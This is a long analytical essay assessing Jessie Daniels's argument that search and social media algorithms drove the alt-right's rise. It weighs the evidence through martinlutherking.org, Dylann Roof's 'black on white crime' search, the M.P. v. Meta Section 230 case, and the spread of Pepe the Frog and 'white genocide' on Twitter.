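# Jessie Daniels on the algorithmic rise of the alt-right

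## What Daniels argues, and the research behind it

The alt-right was a loose, mostly online movement of the 2010s. Its core was white nationalism, the aim of a state or society only for white people or ruled by them. Jessie Daniels, a sociologist at Hunter College in the City University of New York (CUNY), argues that search engines and social media platforms played a large part in the movement's rise. She made this argument in *The Algorithmic Rise of the “Alt-Right”* (2018), a six-page essay in *Contexts*, the magazine of the American Sociological Association. She does not define "algorithm", but her examples make it clear enough that she means the automated rules a platform uses to order search results, rank posts, or suggest accounts, groups and search terms.

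Daniels has studied white supremacist media since the 1990s. For her first book, *White Lies* (1997), she read hundreds of printed newsletters from extremist groups. She recalled in a 2017 article for The Conversation, *What is the online equivalent of a burning cross?*, that the newsletters came from an archive at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that tracks such groups. She then left academia for the tech industry. According to her profile on the CUNY Academic Commons, she worked as a senior producer at Talk City, where her staff ran live online events for large corporations, and then returned to research through a study of young men's health at Rikers Island, the New York jail. Her second book, *Cyber Racism* (2009), follows some of the newsletter groups onto the web. Hunter College's staff page, *Jessie Daniels*, lists her as a full professor and director of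 the master's program in applied digital sociology, and says she is working on a further book in the series, *Combating the Far Right: In the Streets, Online and Around the World*.

Daniels had found talking points in the newsletters that resonated with mainstream politicians, including Pat Buchanan and Bill Clinton, so she already doubted that fringe and centre were clearly separate when she came to the alt-right. For *Cyber Racism* she analysed posts by women on Stormfront, the oldest white supremacist web forum, and interviewed teenagers as they searched the web. In its description of the book, the CUNY Graduate Center calls the sample of teenagers small and credits Daniels with debunking the idea that white supremacists use the internet to "recruit". This seems slightly at odds with her 2018 essay, in which she argues that algorithms connect newcomers with like-minded racists. The difference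 may be due to timing. Daniels finished the book in 2008, and she writes that social media platforms and their algorithms began to change how white nationalists used the internet around then. If so, her own fieldwork on the movement ends at roughly the start of the period the essay covers, and she relies on other people's reporting for the years around 2016.

### The argument of the essay

Daniels finds two popular accounts of the alt-right incomplete. The first holds that the movement expresses a crisis of white identity, with angry white men afraid of losing status. She objects that this account tends to leave out the internet. The second treats the movement as an unfortunate by-product of internet culture. People who favour it often add that filter bubbles, meaning feeds and results that mostly show users what they already agree with, polarised the public and helped memes and fake news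 spread. Daniels argues that this account plays down white nationalism, and she wants to understand white nationalism and the internet together.

Daniels regards "alt-right" as a new name for an old white nationalist ideology. The alt-right uses less Christian symbolism than the Ku Klux Klan did and makes heavy use of antisemitism, but its members want a white ethno-state, as earlier extremists did. She credits the white nationalist Richard Spencer with coining the name in 2008, while Data & Society's *Alternative Influence* credits him only with popularising it. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Waning Storm* (2017) likewise treats the "alt-right" as the most recent iteration of the white supremacist movement.

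In *The Ungovernability of Digital Hate Culture*, Ganesh (2018) describes a more varied movement than Daniels does, treating "alt-right" as an umbrella term for loosely related coalitions that quarrel among themselves. Some came from antifeminist forums or gamer subcultures and others from neo-Nazism. Ganesh thinks they are united less by a consistent ideology than by a shared hostility to liberalism and equality and the belief that white people face a "genocide". If Ganesh is right, the alt-right includes people whom older white supremacist groups had never reached, and internet culture explains more of its rise than Daniels suggests. Her account fits the movement's committed members better than its looser followers.

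Daniels sees the algorithm as the new element and says it does three things. It delivers results that confirm racist notions and connects newcomers to people who share them, as when Dylann Roof, who later murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, searched Google for "black on white crime". It speeds up the spread of white supremacist ideas, as when the cartoon character Pepe the Frog spread from the message board 4chan to mainstream news sites. And, with the help of cable news networks, it moves white supremacist talking points into mainstream politics, as when Donald Trump retweeted accounts that used the hashtag #whitegenocide.

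These claims need different kinds of evidence. Testing the claim about search requires knowing what Google returned for a given query and what the searcher would have found otherwise. Testing the claim about speed requires comparing a meme's actual spread with its spread on a site that doesn't rank content. The claim about mainstream politics is the hardest to test, because television producers and politicians also chose to repeat the material, and the effect of their choices has to be separated from the effect of the algorithms. The extra reach that content gets from a platform's algorithms is usually called algorithmic amplification, a term that is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed. Daniels repeatedly refers to amplification but gives no baseline.

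Daniels's essay is a short piece for general readers that draws on her earlier fieldwork, published journalism and other scholars' books. She does not measure any algorithms in it. The essay is best read as a hypothesis from someone who knows the movement and has worked in the tech industry. She supports it with one argument about the companies and another about the white nationalists.

### The race-less internet

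Daniels attributes the technology industry's part in the rise of the alt-right to its belief in a "race-less" internet, where race does not exist or does not matter. She does not accuse companies of sympathy with white nationalists. Her example of the belief is a 1997 advertisement for a now-defunct telecom company, which promised a place where people could communicate "mind-to-mind", without race, gender or infirmity. A year earlier John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had written *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments to stay out of a new "civilization of the Mind". Daniels thinks Barlow's outlook remains foundational in Silicon Valley.

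She then cites scholars who found race throughout supposedly race-less technology. Anna Everett pointed to the "master" and "slave" disks of the DOS operating system. Lisa Nakamura wrote about the racial categories in drop-down menus, Michele White about the white hand used as a pointer on many screens, and Simone Browne about how digital surveillance draws on methods for controlling enslaved people. André Brock and Miriam Sweeney studied a web browser called Blackbird and a search tool called Ms. Dewey, and Kishonna Gray studied video games. Safiya Noble documented how search engines and autocomplete features suggest racist ideas to users and direct them to white supremacist sites.

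Of the works on this list, as Daniels presents them, only Noble's directly concerns an algorithm that could send a reader to white nationalist material. A white hand on the screen may show whom the designers imagined as users, but it doesn't lead anyone to Stormfront. Daniels connects the two by arguing that companies ignore race while designing a product and avoid discussing it after launch, which leaves an opening for people looking for one.

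This mechanism is plausible, since a team that never asks how a racist might use autocomplete will probably not test for it. Daniels had also written about the ideology before, in a 2015 article on color-blind racism in the technology industry. But the essay has no example of a design decision inside a company, so Daniels is inferring that the industry's professed beliefs shape how its products behave. Executives who are aware of race might also leave racist material up because they believe in free speech or because it brings in money. Daniels mentions both motives near the end of the essay but does not distinguish them from color-blindness. In the abstract, Daniels writes that the internet's racism "was programmed right in", which is a stronger claim than neglect, and the argument about white nationalists does not depend on it.

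### Innovation opportunists

Daniels calls white supremacists "innovation opportunists," early adopters who look for openings in each new medium. Her first case is film. D. W. Griffith's *Birth of a Nation* portrayed the Ku Klux Klan as heroic, and when it opened in 1915, Klansmen paraded outside the theatre. The Klan later founded film companies and made features, including *The Toll of Justice* (1923) and *The Traitor Within* (1924), which it showed at outdoor events, churches and schools. By the mid-1920s it had an estimated five million members. Daniels says film aided this growth, but she doesn't estimate how much.

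The second case is the web. David Duke, a former Klan leader whose newsletter Daniels had read for *White Lies*, predicted in 1998 that the internet would set off "a chain reaction of racial enlightenment". His ally Don Black, another former Klan leader, had already started Stormfront. (Daniels dates this to 1996 in the essay but to 1995 in her article for The Conversation, which matches the Associated Press (2017).) Derek Black, who grew up in the household and later left the movement, remembered having the latest computers and the first broadband connection in the neighbourhood, because the family had to keep the site running. Stormfront eventually had more than 300,000 registered users, according to Don Black, though registrations are a poor measure of how many people were reading.

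Other researchers agree about the early adoption. In *Right-Wing Extremists' Persistent Online Presence*, Conway, Scrivens and Macnair trace it from dial-up bulletin boards to messaging apps and describe the extreme right as quick to take up new tools. Unlike Daniels in *Cyber Racism*, they count recruitment among the uses of these tools. But a habit that goes back to 1915 cannot on its own explain why the movement rose around 2016. According to *Digital Fascism*, a paper on the far right and social media, far-right groups adopted digital technology from the start but had only a marginal impact with it until interactive social media spread. That supports Daniels on the timing, but it doesn't establish that algorithms caused the rise, because interactive media would have given everybody a cheap way to publish to strangers even if no platform had ranked posts.

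### The example of martinlutherking.org

The case Daniels knows best firsthand predates social media. A few years after launching Stormfront, Don Black set up martinlutherking.org, a website that looked like a clumsy tribute to Martin Luther King Jr. but was an attack on him. Daniels calls this a cloaked site, one whose makers hide their authorship to conceal a political aim. She came across it in the late 1990s, when one of her students found it through an online search.

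Daniels dates the site's launch to 1999. The Daily Beast's *MartinLutherKing.Org is Owned by Neo-Nazis* says, based on a records search, that Black bought the domain in 2001. But the site was already running by January 2000, when Salon's *Dissing the King* described it as a Stormfront operation.

The front page invited visitors to bring "the Dream" to their town and to download flyers for their school. The flyers called King a communist and a "sexual deviant" and demanded the repeal of the King holiday. Links led to a "Civil Rights Library", which included a section on Jews by David Duke, and to a discussion forum on Stormfront itself. The owners did disclose their connection, with the words "Hosted by Stormfront" at the very bottom of the page.

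Daniels watched young people aged 15 to 19 try to make sense of such pages. One read out the address and concluded that "they must be dedicated to that", taking ".org" to mean a non-profit organisation that honoured King, which the ending does not guarantee. Nor did the plain design put off another participant, who thought the site looked as if "an individual created it". Few readers reached the last line of the page. Daniels writes that around 85 per cent of people never scroll to the end of a page and that her interviews confirmed this, but interviews with a small group of teenagers can only illustrate such a figure.

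Black deceived readers by using a domain name that anyone could have bought and relying on ordinary reading habits. He didn't need a ranking algorithm, because a student who guessed the address or copied it from a classmate would have been fooled in the same way.

Other sources give more detail than the essay about how readers found the site. Carlson (2007) reported in *Google PageRanks MLK Mistake* that Google still listed it on the first page of results for King's name in January 2007. Don Black recognized the value of this ranking. In a broadcast that the Southern Poverty Law Center covered in *Three Days After Site Goes Down* (2016), he remarked that the site came up "at the top of the search engines". In January 2018, The Daily Beast found it ranked as high as fourth. Its reporters saw it on the first page on several computers, while logged out and in private browsing mode, so the ranking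 was unlikely to reflect just one user's history.

Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, said the site ranked high partly because libraries and other trusted institutions linked to it in tutorials that warned students against it. The ranking system counted those links as signs of authority. The high ranking then brought the site credibility as well as visitors, since, according to Sluis (2009), in *Book Review of Cyber Racism*, the teenagers Daniels interviewed trusted a page more when Google ranked it high.

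This is probably the best evidence for Daniels's thesis among her own examples, but she leaves it out of the essay, which uses martinlutherking.org to illustrate the abuse of domain names. It also fits her charge of neglect. In 2011 a Google spokesperson answered complaints by saying that algorithms determined rankings automatically and that the company omitted only sites that broke the law or maliciously manipulated results. Mic's *Googling 'Martin Luther King' returns neo-Nazi propaganda. Why won't Google fix it?* reported that by 2017 the company was promising better algorithms instead of case-by-case removal, and that months later the site was still on the first page. Nobody seems to have measured how many people reached the site through Google or what they believed afterwards.

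Daniels considers a site like this more insidious than Stormfront, which threatens people openly, because a cloaked site undermines the moral case for civil rights. She describes the aim as moving the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in mainstream debate. Other cloaked sites suggest that slavery "wasn't that bad", and the window has moved once that becomes an acceptable position. Her interviews are good evidence that teenagers misjudged who had written a page, but they do not show a change in what a country is willing to debate.

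### A second nadir

The last part of the essay compares the present with the years from 1877 to 1920, which the historian Rayford Logan called the "nadir of American race relations". In that period, white Americans responded to the progress of people one generation out of slavery with segregation laws and lynching. Daniels suggests that the pattern may be repeating. She treats the period from *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation, to the end of Barack Obama's presidency as a second Reconstruction, and the alt-right as a possible sign of a second nadir. She argues that many white voters saw a Black president and the Black Lives Matter movement as a threat and reacted with what the historian Carol Anderson calls white rage. Daniels calls this reaction "networked white rage" because this time algorithms amplify the backlash and networks carry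 it to white nationalists abroad.

Daniels hedges the history ("if that's what this is") more than the technology. In this historical passage, she treats the backlash as the cause and the algorithm as something that makes it bigger and faster. Elsewhere in the essay she writes that the rise of the alt-right "would not be possible" without the infrastructure the tech industry built, and that the algorithms of search engines and social media facilitated the killings in Charleston and at the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Infrastructure covers much more than ranking, including domain names, web hosting, forums and the ability to post, and martinlutherking.org depended on several of these before any search engine listed it. Her own history also weakens the case for the stronger wording, since the Klan of the 1920s used film projectors, not algorithms, to reach its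 five million members.

None of this refutes the weaker claim that algorithms made an old movement larger or faster than it would otherwise have been, but that claim has to be shown case by case. For Roof's search, the memes on Twitter and the platforms' part in Charlottesville, that means establishing what would have gone differently if the same people had posted the same material and no software had chosen who saw it.

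## Dylann Roof's Google search and the Charleston murders

On 17 June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, shot and killed nine Black people at a Bible study in Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina. The strongest causal claim in Daniels's essay, *The Algorithmic Rise of the “Alt-Right”*, is that algorithms "facilitated" this massacre and the violence in Charlottesville. In Roof's case that could mean that Google served him racist pages, that the pages changed what he believed, or that he would not have killed anyone without them. The evidence that Google served him racist pages is good, the evidence that they changed his beliefs is weaker, and there is almost no evidence on whether he would have killed without them.

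### What Roof said he did

Roof described the search in a manifesto he posted online, and again on video to FBI agents after his arrest. KPBS's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (2017), an article by the radio network NPR, quotes both. Roof wrote that he kept hearing the name of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old shot dead in 2012 by George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer. Eventually he read the Wikipedia article about Martin and decided that Zimmerman was not at fault. The article prompted him to search Google for "black on White crime", and he wrote that he had "never been the same since that day". He told the FBI nearly the same story, but seemed unsure why he had chosen the phrase, saying that "for some reason it made me type in the words".

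Roof said the first website he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search* quotes him describing "pages upon pages of these brutal black on White murders" and asking how the news could make so much of Trayvon Martin while ignoring hundreds of other killings. The pages gave him a false picture. According to FBI figures that the Southern Poverty Law Center cites in *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), white killers killed 82 per cent of white homicide victims and Black killers killed 15 per cent.

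Sources disagree about when Roof made the search. Court documents suggest around 2013, according to NPR, while a lawsuit that one victim's daughter brought against Facebook dates it to 2012. The Council was already publishing this kind of material in May 2012, when it accused a New Jersey newspaper of having "censored" the race of the people alleged to have attacked five white concertgoers. On either date, the search came roughly two to three years before the murders, and Roof could have read much else in that time.

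### How Google could have steered the query

Google could have influenced Roof both by suggesting how to finish his query and by ranking the results. NPR tried both features in December 2016 and January 2017. When the reporters typed "black on", the top suggestion was "black on white crime". When they added a "w", the list continued with "black on white violence", "black on white crime statistics" and "black on white racism". Typing "white on w" also brought up a crime phrase first, but the list went on to "white on white acid" and "white on white kitchen". A Google spokesperson told NPR that the suggestions depend partly on how popular and recent a search term is, and that the company tries to keep hate speech out but doesn't always succeed.

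The autocomplete test is weak evidence about what Roof saw. By December 2016 journalists had been printing his phrase for a year and a half and his trial was in the news, so searches by people curious about the murders may have moved the phrase up the list of suggestions. Roof also said he typed the words, and in the passages NPR quotes he doesn't mention an autocomplete suggestion.

Research on search engines gives a better explanation of the ranking. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for a query that turns up few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, note that far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and far more has been written about basketball. When little has been written about a topic, a few determined writers can fill the first page of results. Search engines at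 the time did not warn users when a search found too little. danah boyd recalled in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) that designers built them to return "something, anything".

When NPR tested "black on white crime", it was closer to what Golebiewski and boyd call a "problematic query" than to an obscure one. Problematic queries are fraught terms that keep returning bad results until someone publishes good pages that outrank them. People who use this phrase have usually already decided that such crime is a special problem. A criminologist with figures on offenders and victims has little reason to use it, while a white supremacist has every reason to repeat it on page after page. A search engine that matches the user's words to the words on web pages will therefore return many extremist pages, even if nobody at the company wants that.

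In NPR's results, a post from the conservative site dailywire.com came first, and New Nation News, a site that promotes racial segregation in prisons, came second. The top five also included the white nationalist magazine American Renaissance, and a link to a forum on the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer appeared further down the first page. The first page also had an article from The Root, but it was an open letter to white people obsessed with "Black-on-Black Crime", so it shared most of the query's words but dealt with a different subject. The Council's site did not appear. Robert Epstein, a psychologist who studies search engines, told NPR that the top two results draw half of all clicks.

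Nobody can reconstruct from public records what Google showed Roof. Results change over time, Google keeps the details of its algorithm secret, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores old web pages but not old search rankings. Roof said he came to the Council's site first, but he may have skipped links that ranked above it. Still, Google very likely showed him racist pages, since he had no obvious reason to name the wrong group and the same query was still returning white supremacist sites several years later.

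It is less clear how much the ranking contributed. A crude index that sorted pages by how often they used the phrase would probably have returned many of the same sites. But Google said that its algorithm also took account of how trustworthy a source was. In Roof's case "it clearly did not", according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *How Google's Search Results Helped Miseducate and Radicalize a Racist Mass Murderer* (2017). The evidence fits the charge that Google failed to correct for a weakness in its product, which is close to what Daniels says about neglect.

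Google's answer to NPR resembled its earlier defence of martinlutherking.org's ranking. The spokesperson said that the company did not endorse hate sites, that search reflected what was on the internet, and that Google removed results only in limited cases, such as illegal content, malware and spam. The company did not comment on Roof. Yet after The Guardian reported in December 2016 that Google was suggesting "are jews evil", the company changed some of its suggestions within hours. In June 2018 the Southern Poverty Law Center wrote that Google "has cleaned up its results" since the Center exposed the problem, though it described no before-and-after test. Google now also places warning banners above the results of some searches. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds, for results that the company judges to be low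 in quality, low in relevance or changing rapidly.

### Whether the pages changed his beliefs

The evidence that the pages changed Roof comes mostly from Roof himself. He wrote the manifesto to persuade people, and a story about an ordinary young man who stumbles on suppressed facts is good propaganda. The story also suited his defence, and his lawyer, David Bruck, told the jury that "every bit of motivation came from things he saw on the internet". Roof repeated the story to the FBI, which makes it less likely that he invented it for his readers, but that statement is also his own account.

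The Southern Poverty Law Center accepts most of this account. It says Roof did not grow up in a racist home and attributes his transformation "at least in part" to the way Google's algorithm can shape "fragile minds". It also says the algorithm immersed him in hate material as he read further, but cites no record of those later searches.

Safiya Noble, whose work on search engines Daniels cites, is more careful, writing that the results "bolstered his already racist outlook" (Noble 2017). She mainly objects that the search did not lead Roof to an authoritative source of crime statistics or to a scholar of race, and that nothing on the page indicated how reliable the results were. According to Pacific Standard, Noble does not necessarily assume in her book *Algorithms of Oppression* that better results would have prevented the massacre. The magazine adds that Roof may have been looking for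 what he found and might have scrolled through pages of other results to reach it. It also reports her argument that advertising shapes the first page of results, but this seems less relevant here, since the article gives no evidence that the Council paid for its place.

The Center describes a conversion, while Noble describes the strengthening of views Roof already held. Roof's own account doesn't settle which is right. He had sided with Zimmerman before he saw the Council's site, but that is weak evidence that he already held those views, because a jury also acquitted Zimmerman. His search phrase is stronger evidence, because most people puzzled by the Martin case would not have thought of it, though autocomplete may have suggested it. Daniels writes that Google helped "confirm and grow his hatred", which is closer to Noble's version. She also writes that Google provided "a community of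 others", but she offers no evidence for this.

Research on other Google users makes Noble's version plausible. In *Searching for Alternative Facts*, Tripodi describes conservatives who distrust the mainstream media and check the news on Google because they consider the search engine neutral. She warns that such searches can reinforce the beliefs people started with. Roof was also checking the news, in a sense, and came away convinced that the media were hiding something.

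In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd argues that the outcome of a search depends on the available content, the algorithm and the searcher's state of mind, and that lonely or disillusioned people are especially vulnerable. In her view, policymakers who asked for algorithms that would not radicalise people were relying on "false logic about media effects". She does not deny that content influences people, and she and Golebiewski worried that white nationalists were using data voids to recruit. In Roof's case, the Council's pages most likely gave a receptive young man a grievance and supposed facts to support it, though how receptive he was beforehand is unknown.

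### The lawsuit against Facebook

Daniels blames social media as well as search, and one victim's family made a similar claim in court. In November 2022, the young daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor Roof murdered, sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. The girl, called M.P. in court papers, hid under a desk in the church with her mother during the shooting, as Stohr (2025) reports in *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*.

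M.P. argued that Facebook makes more money when users engage more and that divisive and racist content gets the most engagement. She said the company had therefore designed an algorithm that promoted such content, especially to people likely to respond to it, and that this had helped to radicalise Roof. She also alleged that Facebook recommended extremist groups and that Roof joined extremist groups on the site. As further evidence, she pointed to the white supremacist symbols he added to his profile photo shortly before the murders. In her complaint, she mentions the Google search only as the start of his radicalisation. She did not sue Google, so the judges had no reason to rule on the search that Daniels writes about.

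The main obstacle was Section 230, a 1996 US law under which online services are generally not liable as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by others, such as users' posts. Congress passed it in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, and could be liable for users' defamatory posts, because it screened the messages on its bulletin boards.

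M.P. tried to get around Section 230 by treating Facebook's algorithm as a defective product. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina, rejected this argument in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc.* on 4 February 2025. The majority accepted that a company can be liable for a defective product it sells online, because such a claim doesn't depend on what anyone has said. But to show that Facebook's algorithm was dangerous, M.P. had to show that it favoured one kind of content over another, and choosing and arranging content is what publishers do. The judges compared Facebook to a newspaper whose editors put the stories they expect to sell on the front page. In their view, Facebook was still acting as a publisher when it automated that choice, and it was up to Congress to narrow Section 230. The same reasoning would probably protect Google's ranking of search results.

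Judge Rushing agreed with her colleagues about the news feed but not about recommendations to join groups. She wrote that Section 230 does not apply when Facebook tells a user about "Groups You Should Join", because those words are Facebook's own, not a third party's. The majority replied that M.P. had not alleged that Roof ever saw those words or joined any particular group because Facebook recommended it. The majority left open whether Section 230 covers such recommendations.

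Courts elsewhere have disagreed even about feeds. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that the ruling conflicts with *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, denied TikTok protection for content its algorithm had selected. On 6 October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal, which left the conflict unresolved and, Stohr reports, ended the suit.

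The lower courts had dismissed the case on the pleadings. At that stage, judges don't weigh evidence. They assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether those would support a legal claim. No court has therefore found what Facebook's algorithm showed Roof or what effect it had on him. M.P.'s lawyers argued in *MP v Meta Petition Reply* (2025) that most courts use Section 230 to spare companies from discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. As long as that continues, they wrote, the public will never learn the full extent of what the companies knew.

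### Whether he would have killed without them

The Fourth Circuit also held that M.P. would have lost even without Section 230, because she had not plausibly alleged proximate cause. South Carolina law requires a plaintiff to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and was a foreseeable result of it. The majority noted that M.P. had not alleged how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how he became radicalised there, and that she offered no facts connecting his use of the site to the murders. Judge Rushing found the question "much closer". She thought M.P. had probably alleged enough to proceed to discovery, though she conceded that causation might be hard to prove.

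The suits over a 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York, where another white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket, have also failed on this point. WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports that New York's highest court dismissed the claims against the social media companies by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. The court relied on proximate cause rather than Section 230 for Meta, Google and Reddit. Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026) reports that one judge in the majority wrote that she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime.

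These rulings depend mainly on whether a company could have foreseen a massacre. They do not settle whether Roof's attack depended on what he read, because that could be true even if no company could have foreseen it. His complaint in his manifesto that other people were doing nothing but "talking on the internet" hints at why he acted. Many people must have read the Council's pages without killing anyone, so the pages alone were not enough to produce a murderer. They could still have been necessary in Roof's case, but nobody has evidence that confirms this or rules it out. It is even harder to show that Google's ranking was necessary, because someone already curious about "black on White crime" could have found the Council through a link on another site or a tip from a friend.

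## How white nationalist memes spread on Twitter in 2016

Daniels also claims that algorithms speed up the spread of white nationalist ideas and move them into mainstream politics. Her main examples are Pepe the Frog and the phrase "white genocide", both of which passed through Twitter. Their spread is easier to trace than Roof's search because much of it happened in dated public posts. Those posts show much more amplification by organised users, a presidential candidate and reporters than by software.

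### What Twitter automated at the time

Until February 2016, Twitter's main feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The exceptions were advertisements and a short digest of missed posts that the company had added a year earlier. On 10 February, Twitter offered users a feed that put the posts it expected them to care about at the top, and in March it made this the default. Twitter had already been automatically listing trending topics since 2008 and suggesting accounts to follow since 2010.

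In *The Algorithmic Rise of the "Alt-Right"*, Daniels writes that algorithms "accelerated and amplified" white nationalist symbols on Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, but she doesn't say which algorithms. 4chan had little algorithmic ranking, since it mostly orders threads by their latest reply and doesn't personalise them. Twitter didn't have a ranked main feed until February 2016, though trends, search or account suggestions could have helped memes spread before then.

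### Pepe the Frog

The artist Matt Furie drew Pepe the Frog in 2005 as a laid-back character in his comic *Boy's Club*, and users of 4chan and other forums turned him into a meme. Politicised versions were appearing by 2014 and 2015, according to Chatham House's *The evolution of the Pepe the Frog meme* (2023). In October 2015 Trump tweeted a picture that blended his likeness with the frog, as MPR News reported in *Pepe croaks* (2017).

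Daniels then relies on The Daily Beast's *How Pepe the Frog Became a Nazi Trump Supporter and Alt-Right Symbol* (2016), for which Olivia Nuzzi interviewed two anonymous Twitter users whom she described as white nationalists. @JaredTSwift told Nuzzi that his side had mixed Pepe with Nazi propaganda to reclaim him from "normies", or mainstream people. @PaulTown_ said the movement had about 30 people, ten of whom had planned the campaign over drinks in late 2015. Daniels gives slightly different numbers in her earlier essay for DAME, *Twitter and White Supremacy, A Love Story*, which describes ten core people with about 30 others helping. She uses the numbers to show how much noise a handful of people can make on a site with 328 million monthly users.

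The numbers may well be invented. In September 2016 both men told The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, that they had fooled Nuzzi. *To Troll the Media* (Suomela, 2019), a bachelor's thesis that quotes the interview, reports that they denied the meetings and the 30 people. @JaredTSwift said he had mixed truth with exaggeration and "sometimes outright lied". They may have lied to The Daily Caller too, so the retraction is no more reliable than the original story. Daniels repeated the original in 2017 and 2018 without mentioning the retraction. She also quotes @JaredTSwift's boast of having moved the Overton window, which is poor evidence that anyone did.

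White nationalists did use Pepe, whoever started it. On 7 January 2016, more than four months before Nuzzi's article, the Republican consultant Cheri Jacobus warned on Twitter that white supremacists used the frog in their propaganda. J.M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, later found Pepe pictures on some of the most active and central accounts in a white nationalist network. It is less clear whether anyone planned this. MPR News' *I guess we need to talk about Pepe the Frog* (2016) left open whether Pepe images had become more racist or racists had begun to use Pepe more. Trump's tweet linking himself to Pepe came in October 2015, so the supposed plotters were not mainly responsible for that link.

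People with large audiences then spread the symbol further. After Jacobus posted her warning, Trump supporters flooded her account with Pepe images, some of them violent. An editor at National Review and a reporter at Politico asked on Twitter what the frog meant and got similar replies. Daniels writes that Pepe had made it into a Hillary Clinton speech by August 2016. Clinton did attack the alt-right in a speech on 25 August, but Pepe does not appear in the transcript published as *Read Hillary Clinton’s Full Speech on Donald Trump and the ‘Alt-Right’* (Toh, 2016).

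Pepe became prominent in the campaign in September. Clinton called half of Trump's supporters a "basket of deplorables", and on 10 September Trump's eldest son posted a picture of "The Deplorables" that showed Pepe among his father's allies. Two days later Clinton's campaign published an explainer that called Pepe a symbol associated with white supremacy. According to Suomela, the explainer cited The Daily Beast and exaggerated @JaredTSwift's standing by calling the account a "prominent white supremacist". The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, added Pepe to its database of hate symbols on 27 September.

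People who followed the Pepe meme closely tend to credit people with its spread. Matthew Schimkowitz, an editor at the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, said in KSJD's *What Pepe the Frog's Death Can Teach Us About the Internet* (2017) that Pepe's white nationalist meaning "kind of exploded" when the Trump campaign retweeted a version with Trump's hair. *The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) puts more weight on the press. Phillips interviewed 50 people who knew the news media well, mostly about centre-left outlets. One of them, the reporter Ashley Feinberg, thought the far right could not have got such attention "without journalists reporting on them". Reporters may overrate their own importance, but the chain of posts and articles supports Feinberg here. Twitter's trending list or search results may have shown Pepe to some of these reporters, though nobody has produced evidence of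 this.

### "White genocide"

"White genocide" is the claim that immigration, intermarriage and multiculturalism are wiping out white people. The white nationalist Bob Whitaker coined the version of the slogan that his followers used. Daniels writes that he posted it on 4chan and Reddit in 2015 and then on Twitter, where he sometimes addressed Trump directly.

In late January 2016 Trump retweeted an insult to his rival Jeb Bush from an account called @WhiteGenocideTM. Daniels counts two more retweets of the account soon afterwards. She says it belonged to Whitaker, but *Nazis vs. ISIS on Twitter* (Berger 2016) lists other accounts for him, so it is uncertain who owned it. The campaign called the retweets accidents. Andrew Anglin, who ran the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer, took them as a covert signal.

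Clinton said in her August speech that Trump had taken a bigot with "a few dozen followers" and spread his message to 11 million people. This was a campaign attack, and many of Trump's followers would not have been looking at Twitter when the retweet appeared. But she was right that his account amplified the message. Trump or someone on his staff pressed the retweet button, and Twitter put the post into his followers' feeds, which were still chronological. The button is an affordance, a design feature that makes some uses easy and others hard. Twitter's designers were responsible for it, but it did not select this post over any other.

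Daniels adds two figures about Trump's ties to this network, but both are weak evidence. She reports that 67.5 per cent of the leading accounts using #WhiteGenocide followed Trump by mid-March 2016. Without the same percentage for other politically active conservatives, readers can't tell whether that is high, and the figure doesn't show that anyone followed him because of the retweets. The other figure comes from Marshall Kirkpatrick, a social media analyst who looked at 21 people Trump had retweeted in one week. Six followed major white nationalist accounts, and 13 followed more than one account that had used #whitegenocide. Kirkpatrick concluded that Trump "mostly retweets white supremacists". But six is fewer than a third of 21, and following accounts that have used a hashtag does not make someone a white supremacist. That week could also have been unusual.

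Berger's study is better evidence. He counted the followers of 18 prominent American white nationalist accounts, including those of David Duke and the American Nazi Party, and found about 25,000. Fortune (2016) reports a total of about 3,500 in 2012. Daniels correctly quotes the resulting increase of about 600 per cent. Twitter as a whole roughly doubled over those years, so general growth explains little of the increase.

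Berger himself describes other problems with the count. He changed some of the 18 accounts between years as new groups appeared. Many users shared links to apps that build up follower numbers, so the totals are probably inflated. Some followers also may not have been sympathizers. When Berger checked a sample of 200 from the 4,000 accounts he ranked as most relevant, 6 per cent showed no sympathy with white nationalism and another 7 per cent were unclear. He also warned that his data could not show the size of the whole movement, a limit Daniels acknowledges.

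The dates matter more for Daniels's argument, because Berger collected his 2016 data in April, only about a month after ranking became the default. Almost all the growth he measured came before that change. He attributes the growth to organised activists, some of whom posted hundreds of times a day, to rising use of social media by people already interested in white nationalism, and to trolls. He thinks Trump's candidacy probably helped too. He also notes that Twitter suspended very few of these accounts while suspending Islamic State supporters in large numbers, so the company affected the result through its enforcement rather than its ranking.

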